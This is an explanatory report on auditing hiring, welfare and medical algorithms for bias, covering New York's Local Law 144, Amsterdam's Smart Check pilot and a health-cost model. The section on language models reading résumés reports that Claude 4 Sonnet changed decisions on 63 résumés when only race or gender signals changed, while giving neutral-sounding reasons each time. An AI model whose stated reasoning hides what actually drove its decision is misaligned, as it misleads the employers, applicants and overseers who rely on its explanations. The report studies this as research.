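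Employers and auditors usually judge the ratio by the four-fifths rule, a guideline that US federal agencies have long used. A selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages a group. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that handles workplace discrimination, has called the rule "merely a rule of thumb". It isn't the legal test for discrimination, and Local Law 144 does not mention it.

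The rule takes no account of how many people applied, as two invented employers show:

| Employer | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 40 of 100 | 28 of 100 | 0.70 | 1.8 |
| Large | 4,000 of 10,000 | 3,600 of 10,000 | 0.90 | 5.8 |

The last column measures the gap between the two selection rates against the gap that chance tends to produce:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

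Here p₁ and p₂ are the selection rates for men and women, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for everyone. For the small employer, the gap is 0.12 and the denominator is 0.067, so z is 1.8. If the software treated men and women alike, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 7 times in 100. By convention, statisticians rule out chance only when that figure is below 5 in 100, which corresponds to a z of about 2 or more. For the large employer, the gap is 0.04 but the denominator is 0.0069, and a gap at least this large would occur by chance less than once in 100 million times.

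The small employer fails the four-fifths rule because of a difference that could be due to chance. The large one passes, although its software certainly selects women less often than men. To match the men's selection rate, the small employer would have needed to select 12 more women and the large one 400 more.

The department's sample audit has the same weakness. It shows invented results for about 2,600 applicants, and the only ratio below 0.8 is for Native American women, at 0.79. The software selected 7 of the 17 women in that group, and selecting one more would have raised the ratio to 0.90. An auditor may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, as these women do, but must then explain why and give the raw numbers. This avoids some false alarms but routinely leaves the smallest groups without a ratio.

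Small groups can also distort everyone else's ratio. In the department's sample audit of a scoring tool, two groups share the highest scoring rate, 75%. One has 16 Hispanic men and the other has 4 Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men. Every other group's ratio is calculated against the rate for those 20 people. Reporting the uncertainty beside each ratio would make the comparison fairer, but the department does not require statistical significance.

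A lenient screen can also produce a high ratio. If software passes 98% of men and 90% of women, the ratio is 0.92, but the software rejects women five times as often as men.

### What the ratio leaves out

An impact ratio does not measure whether the software picks good employees. A program that chose applicants at random would be useless, but it would score close to 1.00 in a large enough sample. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that under civil rights law, the question for any screening device is whether it measures what the job requires. This is again the problem of construct validity, which a New York bias audit does not have to address.

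The required categories are sex, race and ethnicity. Age, disability and pregnancy are missing, although employers have long discriminated on all three grounds in hiring. Auditors can add them, but hardly any do.

The calculation for scores also doesn't account for how employers use them. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 500 of each score above the median. The published ratio is 1.00, which indicates parity. If the employer interviews only the top 200, and 140 of those are men, the selection rates are 14% for men and 6% for women, a ratio of 0.43. An audit at the employer's threshold would detect this disparity, but the rules specify the median.

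Auditors may also pool different jobs and different employers. For example, software might select 50% of white and 30% of Black applicants for office jobs, and 30% of white and 50% of Black applicants for warehouse jobs. With 500 applicants from each group for each job, the pooled rates are both 40% and the ratio is 1.00, but each job alone has a ratio of 0.60. In *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, Dunham (2026) reports on a Stanford study that found hiring tools can pass bias audits and still discriminate by race and role.

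Most employers screen people more than once. If a résumé screen, a recorded interview and an online test each have an impact ratio of 0.85 for the same group, all three pass the four-fifths rule, but their combined ratio is 0.61, below the rule's 0.8 threshold.

### What employers published

Very few audits appeared at first. An early search by Wright and colleagues found 13 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The researchers could not conclude that employers that had posted neither had broken the law, since any of them might have decided that its software wasn't covered. They called this situation "null compliance".

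The fullest study is *Auditing the Audits*, a 2025 conference paper by Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, whose lead author works at the American Civil Liberties Union. The team spent hundreds of hours searching for audits published between July 2023 and early November 2024, and found 44 reports from 31 organisations, containing 116 audits of individual tools. Some employers had replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, and one report disappeared before the team had saved it properly.

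The team found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, although more than 98% of them use software to track applicants. This gap suggests that the law reaches only a small part of the market. It does not show how many companies are breaking the law, because not all of that software scores people and not all of those companies hire in New York.

Of the 116 audits, 53% contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. None of the low ratios came from comparing men with women alone. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, non-white applicants had a rate less than four-fifths of the rate for white applicants, and the rest followed no clear pattern. Since an audit can report more than 20 ratios, some for tiny groups, chance must account for part of the 53%, but readers can rarely tell how much from the published figures.

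More than half the audits (54%) also reported a ratio above 1, which the definition rules out. This usually happened because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison.

### Applicants of unknown race or sex

Applicants often decline to state their race or sex, and 83% of the audits lacked this information for some applicants. In several audits, the people left out far outnumbered those counted. The department forbids auditors to guess the missing information from names or use software to infer it.

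Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much applicants whose group is unknown could change a group's selection rate. If a group has *a* known applicants, *s* of whom were selected, and *x* applicants are of unknown group, the group's true selection rate must lie between *s*/(*a* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*)/(*a* + *x*). Both limits assume that all the unknown applicants belong to this group. The lower limit assumes that the software rejected them all, and the upper limit assumes that it selected them all.

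In the department's sample audit, the software selected 170 of 390 Black applicants, which is 0.84 times the white selection rate of 52%. Another 250 applicants were of unknown sex or race. If all 250 were Black, the selection rate for Black applicants would be 27% (170/640) if the software rejected all of them and 66% (420/640) if it selected all of them. The ratio to the white rate could therefore be anywhere from 0.51 to 1.27, so the sample result looks like a narrow pass but is compatible with a bad failure.

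The researchers acknowledge that those limits are extreme. Under the worst-case assumption, 70% of the published ratios could be below 0.8. When they instead assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the share fell to 28%.

The employer can narrow the range by counting how many of the unknown applicants its software selected, which it already knows. If the count was 125 of the 250 in the sample, the worst case for Black applicants is that all 125 rejected people were Black and none of the selected people were, which gives a ratio of 0.64 instead of 0.51. The best case falls from 1.27 to 1.11. The rules do not require auditors to publish the count.

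### Test data and shared audits

An audit must normally use historical data from real applicants. When there isn't enough, the auditor may use test data instead, for which the city has set no requirements. About 16% of the reports did so. Some auditors generated applicants' scores at random, and one set of test data gave every group exactly the same selection rate. In a large sample, random scores give all groups nearly equal selection rates, so the audit will look good whether or not the software is biased.

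Three-quarters of the reports used historical data, but often not the employer's alone. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted audits of tools from the vendor HireVue with so many identical figures that Gerchick and colleagues think they probably came from the same analyses. The rules permit this if each employer has contributed its data or is new to the tool, but a JetBlue applicant still cannot tell from the page how the tool treats JetBlue's applicants.

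Vendors and auditors nevertheless drew broad conclusions. One vendor wrote that its audit ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", but did not publish how many applicants were in each group. One auditor rated tools "passed" even though it lacked demographic data on most applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

### The Comptroller's audit of the city

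In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, published a review of how the city had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The review called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City staff had identified one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the Comptroller's staff identified at least 17 potential violations when they reviewed the same 32.

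The potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the public posting, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They are "potential" because nobody has ruled on them. DLA Piper's account gives the same numbers. Both accounts come from firms that gain if employers expect stricter enforcement. DLA Piper is a law firm that advises employers, and Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting Group, which sells bias audits and conducted the HireVue audits with the repeated figures.

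The 32 companies were also unusually compliant. Researchers at Cornell University and the ACLU had listed them because they had published audits. The comparison therefore shows how poorly the city checked published audits, but it does not cover employers that published none.

The city relied mainly on complaints to catch violations. The Comptroller's staff tested the system by calling 311, the city's telephone line for public services, and 75% of their calls about hiring software never reached the department. One test caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. Complaints are also poorly suited to enforcing this law because rejected applicants usually learn about the software from the employer's notice, and an employer that ignores the law doesn't send one.

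The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to depend on complaints. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, consult the city's technology office, examine bias audits more closely and monitor whether employers renew them each year. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a way to find violations without them, or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had identified. These refusals leave the biggest gap in enforcement unaddressed, because a low number of complaints is weak evidence of compliance when most test complaints are misrouted.

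The department has changed more than the law has in 2026. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, and Mayor Zohran Mamdani has given it more money and staff. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's warning to clients, tells companies to inventory their hiring tools in case the department contacts them. Levine's plan for AI emphasizes enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. The department must divide its attention among hiring software, prices, subscriptions and chatbots. In August 2026 the official web page on the law, NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, still said enforcement "will begin" on July 5, 2023, and mentioned no amendment. The New York City Council's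 *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how these tools affect employees.

### Lawsuits

An applicant who believes that software discriminated has to rely on older laws. Under the Civil Rights Act of 1964, a hiring practice can be unlawful if it disproportionately excludes one group and the employer cannot justify it by the needs of the job, even if no one intended to discriminate. This is the doctrine of disparate impact, and the four-fifths rule grew out of it. Burrows considers the doctrine one of the few existing ways to hold anyone accountable for automated hiring, and writes that the Trump administration is attacking it. According to Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*, federal officials argued in a June 2026 memo that enforcing the doctrine contradicts the employment part of the Act.

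As federal agencies pull back, private lawsuits and state and city law matter more. Mills describes two cases that test different legal theories. One of them, *Mobley v. Workday*, concerns whether the vendor of hiring software, and not only the employer, can face discrimination claims. Local Law 144 places no duty on vendors, so a ruling against Workday would reach companies that the city's audit rules don't cover.

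*Kistler v. Eightfold AI* concerns the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a federal law on reports that companies compile about individuals. The plaintiffs argue that a score for a job applicant is such a report and carries the same duties. This claim doesn't require proof of bias, and if it succeeds, it could help applicants whom the software scored using wrong information, a harm that a table of group averages doesn't show.

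### Language models that read résumés

A low impact ratio does not show why a group did badly. The software may have reacted to race or sex, or the applicants may have differed in experience. To separate these explanations, testers can submit the same résumé twice, changing only a signal of identity, usually the name. Any difference in the response must then come from that signal or from what the reader infers from it. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan used this method, called a paired-résumé test, on human employers two decades ago in "Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?"

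The method suits large language models because a researcher can submit thousands of pairs in an afternoon. In earlier experiments, Tamkin and colleagues used short invented scenarios, and Veldanda and colleagues used real résumés. Both groups found that a simple instruction not to discriminate removed most or all of the difference by race and gender.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, repeated those tests and then made them more like real recruitment. They had models screen 111 real résumés from information technology, with names that signalled a Black or white, male or female candidate. Every prompt included one of four warnings against bias. In the realistic versions they added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its public careers page, or told the model to accept only the top 10%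 of candidates. They measured the gap between groups in the share of candidates whom the model would interview:

| What the model received | Gap between Black and white candidates |
|---|---|
| Simple prompt | Under 2 percentage points in four open models, near zero in three commercial ones |
| Details about Meta, yes-or-no answer | 6 to 9 points in the commercial models, up to 11 in the open ones |
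| Details about Meta, reasoning before the answer | No measurable gap in the commercial models |
| Details about Meta, reasoning, and only the top 10% accepted | The gap returned |

The commercial models were GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The older Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced Claude 4 Sonnet under the top-10% instruction because the newer model rejected almost everyone. Every gap favoured Black over white candidates and women over men. The researchers suspected that Meta's language about diversity was causing the gap, but it stayed about the same size when they removed that language.

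This direction is compatible with the New York audits, even though many of their low ratios were for non-white applicants. Bias audits compare real groups of people with different careers and cover many kinds of software, while the experiment isolates the effect of a name on one model. An advantage in either direction would be discrimination, and an auditor who looked only for harm to Black applicants would have missed this advantage.

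The impact ratio for such a gap is lower when the employer is more selective. A 9-point difference in selection rates gives a ratio of 0.82 when the rates are 50% and 41%, which passes the four-fifths rule, but only 0.55 when they are 20% and 11%.

A recruiter would not have detected the bias by reading the models' explanations. Karvonen and Marks searched the written reasoning for any mention of race or gender, by keyword and with another model, and found none. In one condition, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when only the signal of the applicant's race or gender changed, and it gave neutral-sounding reasons every time.

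Deleting names does not reliably remove bias either. The researchers added membership of a college's alumni network to anonymous résumés. Models favoured candidates linked to Howard or Morehouse, both historically Black colleges, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. This comparison isolates the effect of race less well than changing a name does, because colleges also differ in prestige and other respects.

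What did work was a change inside the model. As a language model reads, it represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers. The researchers averaged these lists over texts about Black people and over texts about white people, and took the difference as a direction, u, that encodes race. They did the same for gender. Then, wherever the model's list v pointed along such a direction, they moved it to the midpoint, b, between the two groups:

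v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u

The term ⟨v, u⟩ measures how far v extends along u. After the change, candidates of both races have the same value along u, and the rest of v is unchanged. The gap fell to under 2.5 points in every realistic setting and usually to under 1. It also shrank in the college experiment, which is the best evidence that race had caused that result. On a general knowledge test, the four open models' scores fell by 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points. An employer that rents a commercial model cannot make this change, because the change requires access to the model's internal workings.

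These results are direct evidence that a good score on a simple bias test may not carry over to a more realistic one, but they are weaker evidence about actual hiring. The "realistic" prompts were still simulations, mostly without the detailed job description that a real screening prompt would contain, and they covered one occupation, two races and two genders. The models date from 2025 or earlier. Other experiments have found smaller biases, including a large study by An and colleagues, cited by Karvonen and Marks, that included job descriptions and locations and found biases of only 1 to 2%. Testing whether any of these tests predicts bias in use would require running them on a hiring tool and comparing the results with an employer's records from using the same tool.

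Until then, the safest approach is to test with the employer's own prompt, job advertisement and threshold, and to repeat the test when any of them changes. New York is less strict and lets an employer rely on a bias audit for a year. In these experiments, adding one sentence about accepting the top 10% brought a bias back.

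## Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model: fair in testing, biased in the pilot

Between 2019 and 2023, the city of Amsterdam built and tested Smart Check, a model that scored applications for welfare benefits and selected which to investigate. The city tested it for bias on past applications, corrected the bias it found, and then piloted the model on live applications, where different biases appeared. The city ended the pilot in November 2023.

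The Netherlands already had a bad record with welfare-fraud software. In 2020 a court in The Hague ruled a national fraud-detection system called SyRI unlawful, according to *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency. In a separate scandal over childcare benefits, the authorities used an algorithm to draw up risk profiles and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes how Amsterdam's officials set out to do better. It is a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* and the non-profit newsroom Lighthouse Reports.

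In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads every welfare application and can pass suspicious ones to investigators, who may demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit the applicant's home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to figures from Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser for the city. Smart Check was meant to take over the caseworker's first screening, send fewer people to the investigators and find more real errors among them. The city projected that it would keep up to 125 people out of debt collection and save €2.4 million a year. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes the aim as preventing debt rather than catching fraudsters, since people who are overpaid have to repay the money.

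### The model and its training data

Smart Check gave each applicant a risk score based on 15 data points, including earlier applications for benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The city left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity. It sent any application that scored above 0.56 for further checks.

The model was an explainable boosting machine, a type that adds up a separate contribution from each data point. In its basic form, with r for the risk score and x₁ to x₁₅ for the data points:

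log(r/(1 − r)) = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₅(x₁₅)

Training determines the starting value b and the shape of each function f. Staff can plot every f as a curve and see how much an applicant's assets, for example, raised or lowered the score. The city preferred this to a more opaque model because caseworkers and applicants could learn why the software had flagged someone. The curves don't show whether a data point is a proxy for a migration background, so checking for that requires a subgroup test.

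The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, and its own staff had decided both whom to investigate and what counted as a finding. The city admitted that the label "investigation-worthy" was open to interpretation. If investigators treated a muddled form as suspicious when a migrant submitted it but as an honest mistake when a Dutch applicant did, the model would learn to treat characteristics common among migrants as warning signs. The city consulted Sennay Ghebreab, who directs the Civic AI Lab at the University of Amsterdam, and he warned of historic biases of this kind.

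The records also lacked anyone caseworkers had not suspected, which can push the bias the other way. If caseworkers needed less evidence to suspect migrants, the files on migrants would contain a larger share of innocent people, and the model could learn to associate migrants' characteristics with a lower risk of fraud. Nobody can tell from the files alone which effect is stronger.

### Choosing the error to equalise

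The city decided that wrongful investigations should fall equally on different groups. Its measure was the false positive share, the number of people wrongly flagged divided by everyone in the group. This differs from the false positive rate, which divides by only the people who did not need investigating. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives several measures for the original model:

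| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive share | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Dutch applicants did worse on the last measure, an example of the conflict between fairness measures that the COMPAS dispute exposed. The city rejected that measure because it concerns how efficient the predictions are rather than the harm to people investigated without cause. The false positive share is also more practical, because an auditor can calculate it without finding out how many bad applications the model missed.

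Measuring wrongful flags as a share of all applicants in a group makes the gap look smaller, though. By that measure, non-Dutch applicants were 1.3 times as likely as Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged, but the ratio was 1.7 for the false positive rate, which counts only people who did not need investigating. The figures in the table imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in this data merited investigation, against 47% of the Dutch, so a smaller share of non-Dutch applicants could be wrongly flagged. If the city had lowered the share of all non-Dutch applicants wrongly flagged to 13.7%, equal to the Dutch share, the false positive rate would still have been 34% for non-Dutch applicants and 26% for Dutch ones. In everyday use, where few applicants from any group merit investigation, the two measures give nearly the same result.

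### The first test and the correction

In May 2022 the city's analysts ran the first version of the model on applications from the previous year. Investigators re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch citizenship were 30% more likely than Dutch citizens to be wrongly flagged, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. Men were 14% more likely than women to be wrongly flagged.

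The city ran the same test on its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do before they automate a task. The caseworkers had the opposite bias and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. This comparison allowed Lighthouse Reports to conclude that the model was overall more biased against vulnerable groups than the process it was meant to replace.

To correct the model, the city reweighted its training data. Reweighting leaves the records as they are but makes some count for more than others during training. A common recipe compares the number of records in each category with the number there would be if the outcome had nothing to do with group membership. In an invented set of 1,000 past investigations, half of them of people with a Western nationality:

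| Past investigations | Records | Expected if group made no difference | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, investigation-worthy | 200 | 250 | 1.25 |
| Western, not investigation-worthy | 300 | 250 | 0.83 |
| Non-Western, investigation-worthy | 300 | 250 | 0.83 |
| Non-Western, not investigation-worthy | 200 | 250 | 1.25 |

Each weight is the expected number divided by the actual number. After weighting, half of each group counts as investigation-worthy, so the model gains less from using a substitute for nationality, such as the number of addresses. Amsterdam moved the weights of the four categories in these directions.

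On past cases, the correction gave Western and non-Western applicants almost the same false positive share, as the city wanted, and internal tests suggested the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the city had corrected only for nationality, and men were still wrongly flagged more often. The gap in the share of flags that were wrong grew substantially. The disparity also grew for full-time parents, whom the first version had already wrongly flagged more often than other people. Lighthouse Reports discovered the effect on parents; a city spokesperson later said the city's analysis had not looked at whether applicants had children.

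### What the advisers and the recipients said

The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. The Participation Council, a 15-member advisory committee of benefit recipients, advocates and other representatives, did not. City staff first presented the plan to the council in autumn 2021. In response to its members' comments, the city used fewer data points and stopped using age. After two more meetings the members still objected to the whole idea, and in March 2022 they wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and "should be discontinued". They argued that scoring everyone was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

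A hypothetical example illustrates their argument about proportion. If 48 of 1,600 applications (3%) are bad, a model that catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 10% of the other applicants would flag about 193 people. Of these, 155 (80%) would have done nothing wrong, even if the model's errors were spread proportionally across every group. The city could answer that it was also looking for honest mistakes, which are more common than fraud and can also put people in debt.

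Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had advised the city informally for nearly two years, also objected on technical grounds. He wrote to officials that reweighting by nationality might help migrants as a whole but still leave the model biased against migrant women, or against migrant women in particular postcodes. The city later gave Lighthouse Reports results for eight groupings, which covered sex, age, citizenship and parenthood only one at a time. These results could have hidden a gap like the one for Black women in the British face-search test.

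The city went ahead with the pilot. Paul de Koning, who managed it, said of the test results, "Because it was fair … we could continue the process." Members of the elected city council learned of the pilot only in March 2023, the month it was due to start. One of them, Elisabeth IJmker, felt that officials were informing the council rather than asking it to decide.

### The live pilot

The pilot ran in 2023, from April to July according to the city and from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports. The model processed nearly 1,600 applications, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation. Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the city's public entry on Smart Check, sets out the safeguards. An enforcement officer first checked whether a flagged application deserved investigation, a second officer investigated it, and a third employee decided on the benefit.

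The city had two criteria, whether the model treated groups fairly and whether it detected bad applications better than caseworkers. It failed on both. It flagged more people than caseworkers had, although its purpose was to flag fewer, and the chance that an investigation would find something barely changed. Neither of the two main accounts states the number of people flagged or the number of investigations that found a problem. They do report which groups the errors fell on:

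| Stage | More often wrongly flagged, by nationality | More often wrongly flagged, by sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First version, past applications | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted version, past applications | Nearly equal | Men |
| Reweighted version, live pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

The accounts disagree about the pilot's design. The Pulitzer Center article describes a caseworker reviewing each application alongside the model, while Lighthouse Reports' technical account describes the model fully replacing the caseworkers' screening. If the technical account is right, the city could compare the pilot's results only with caseworkers' earlier screening of other applicants.

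Lighthouse Reports checked these results without seeing individual records, which data protection law barred the city from releasing. The journalists sent their tests to officials, who ran them on the real data and returned totals. *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes this as the first arrangement of its kind that Lighthouse Reports knows of. It gave the journalists far more access than uninvited auditors normally get, but they had to trust the city's calculations, and the city couldn't reproduce all of its own earlier results. The journalists saw no sign that anyone had altered the figures.

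### Why the bias may have reversed

The excess of flags probably arose because more than half of the training records were investigation-worthy, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people. The same score therefore implies a lower chance of meriting investigation among live applications than in the training data. Suppose that half the training cases merited investigation, that a score of 0.56 there meant a 56% chance, and that 7% of live applications merited investigation. The odds for a live application with the same score would be (56/44) × (7/93), or about 0.096, so an applicant just over the threshold would have only about a 9% chance of meriting investigation. Lighthouse Reports considers this part of the problem easy to fix by raising the threshold.

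The reversed bias is harder to explain, though chance may have contributed to the gap between the sexes. If the 1,600 applicants were half men and half women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 men and 98 women, the gap would be about 22%. The test applied earlier to the two New York employers gives a z of 1.4, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about 15 times in 100. If the model wrongly flagged 240 men and 293 women, the gap would still be about 22%, but z would be 2.8, too high to comfortably attribute to chance. Whether chance is a plausible explanation therefore depends on how many people the model wrongly flagged.

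The applicants may also have changed by 2023. The city adjusted the weights to suit one set of past investigations and checked the result against applications from 2021 and early 2022. Nationality was not an input to the model, so the correction had to rely on data such as addresses and assets. If these were related to nationality differently in 2023, weights that had previously balanced the errors could overcorrect. Correcting for nationality can also shift errors by sex or parenthood, because those groups also differ in housing, income and benefit history.

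Another possible explanation is bias among the investigators. A flag counted as wrong when they found nothing, and both the pilot and the caseworkers' own screening produced more wrong flags for women and for Dutch nationals. If investigators confirmed suspicions about foreigners more readily, some wrong flags of non-Dutch applicants would be recorded as correct, and Dutch applicants would appear to be wrongly flagged more often by comparison. The city could test this by having a second investigator judge a sample of files with names and nationalities removed. It could also investigate a random sample of applications, whatever their scores. Algorithm Audit's *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering*, advice from a Dutch non-profit on a similar model in Rotterdam, recommends mixing random samples into the selection so that a model doesn't keep learning from its own choices.

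### Two readings of the decision to stop

Rutger Groot Wassink, who ran social affairs for Amsterdam, told the city council in late November 2023 that he had stopped the pilot. He said some months later that he would have found a pilot with so much bias "very difficult to justify". De Koning and others on the team had wanted about another year to refine the model. The city estimates that it spent €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

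The audit was arguably a success. The city named its criteria in advance, tried the model on a limited number of people and abandoned it when it failed to meet those criteria. Few public bodies do as much. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, and France's social security agency confirmed that it had never audited its own model for bias. Amsterdam's live pilot was decisive because the corrected model had passed its tests on past applications. The city's register entry shows how misleading those earlier results would have been on their own. The entry, last changed in September 2025, lists the model as out of use but still describes it as better than staff at choosing applications and fairer on almost all sensitive characteristics.

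Bias remained after Amsterdam stopped the model. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, points out that the city went back to caseworkers whom its own analysis had found to be biased. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, asks why AI systems should meet a higher standard than people do. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times. Elsewhere in the Dutch benefits system, the fraud unit of the UWV, the national benefits agency, fines people with non-Dutch surnames more often and more heavily, according to an internal analysis described in *Minister seeks inquiry into benefit fines for non-Dutch surnames* (Gore-Langton, 2026).

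The recipients' representatives objected to scoring applicants for suspicion at all, so no error rate could have met their objection. Had the pilot gone well, the city could have used the good fairness result to justify continuing over their protests. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) calls this danger "bias laundering". Officials make a political choice about what to predict, technicians turn it into a target, and an audit of the technical work then lends authority to the choice. The paper does not discuss Amsterdam, but it recommends that audits establish who defined the problem, who controls the system, who benefits, who bears the errors, and who can contest a decision. Amsterdam would do well on control because it disclosed its code. It would do badly on who defined the problem, because the people it planned to score could influence the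 list of data points but not the decision to score them.

This reading is persuasive about the limits of the audit, and de Koning's remark suggests that a fairness result did serve as permission to proceed. It is less persuasive as a case against Smart Check, because caseworkers were already judging every applicant for signs of irregularity, and rejecting the model left people under that suspicion. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, accepts that the existing system discriminates too and says the council always said so. She and other advocates wanted the city to deal with the cost of living, the burden of paperwork and its distrust of recipients. De Zwart asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare and have not applied.

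Officials cannot easily guess how such a system looks to the people it scores. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025) reports surveys of more than 3,200 people in the United States and Britain, who chose between a slow decision by a person and a faster one by AI with a higher risk of wrongful rejection. Benefit recipients were less willing than others to accept the AI. People not receiving benefits overestimated recipients' trust in it, even when paid for accurate guesses. Offering a right of appeal changed little. The choices were hypothetical, and none of the respondents faced Amsterdam's system.

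Dutch advisory bodies and campaigners have since moved towards the recipients' position. In May 2026 the State Commission against Discrimination and Racism urged the government to stop using large-scale data analysis to look for fraud (NL Times, *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt*, 2026). The commission concluded that the government's pragmatic approach to profiling is "untenable" (University of Amsterdam, *Risk profiling by the government*, 2026). Amnesty International wants a legal ban on risk-profiling algorithms in government (van Trigt, *Amnesty International*, 2026). Algorithm Audit would still allow them for welfare under strict conditions. One of these, which Amsterdam had met, is that the algorithms exclude protected characteristics such as gender.

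The city has given up on the idea for its own welfare applications. "Niente, zero, nada," Bodaar told the journalists in 2025, adding that starting with one of the most complicated systems had perhaps been unfortunate. A spokesperson defended Amsterdam's policy as one of trust towards people who make mistakes, and blamed national law for requiring municipalities to punish them.

The City of Amsterdam's *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI* now presents Smart Check as an example of participation and calls the Participation Council's input "valuable", without mentioning that the council asked the city to stop. The city abolished the council in January 2024. According to the published decision, which does not mention Smart Check, an evaluation had found that the arrangement was not working properly (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). Former members of the council cannot be appointed to its successor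 (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2025).

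## Medical tools: good scores, different results with patients

Amsterdam's welfare model did well on past applications but badly on live ones. Medical software has had similar problems, and researchers have often been able to work out why because hospitals keep detailed records of what happened to each patient. One widely used American program made accurate predictions, but it predicted the cost of care rather than illness. A warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did much worse at a Michigan hospital than its vendor's figures suggested. Chatbots that could name an illness from a full written description did not help people who had to describe the illness themselves.

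### A program that predicted costs instead of illness

American health systems run care management programmes that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so algorithms pick out the patients who seem to need them most. By industry estimates, algorithms of this type score about 200 million people in the United States each year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, audited one of them at a large academic hospital, using records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. They had no contact with the manufacturer until they had finished, but they could see the algorithm's inputs, its scores and the quantity it predicted.

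The program used a year of a patient's insurance claims, but not the patient's race, to predict their total medical costs for the next year. For the care programme, the hospital automatically identified patients who scored above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

The scores were fair when judged by costs. Black and White patients with the same score later cost about the same, for example $5,147 and $4,995 at the median score. The researchers then compared the health of patients with equal scores. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Laboratory tests and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

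Both results can be true because the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less a year. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several causes, including difficulty getting to appointments, mistrust of the health system and bias among doctors. Making the program better at predicting costs would not have removed the gap.

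The kind of impact ratio New York requires would have wrongly suggested bias against White patients. Black patients made up 12% of the sample but 17.7% of those above the automatic threshold. The program selected about 4.5% of Black patients and 2.8% of White patients, a ratio of 0.63 for White patients, which fails the four-fifths rule. An auditor could detect the bias against Black patients only by checking how ill the selected patients were.

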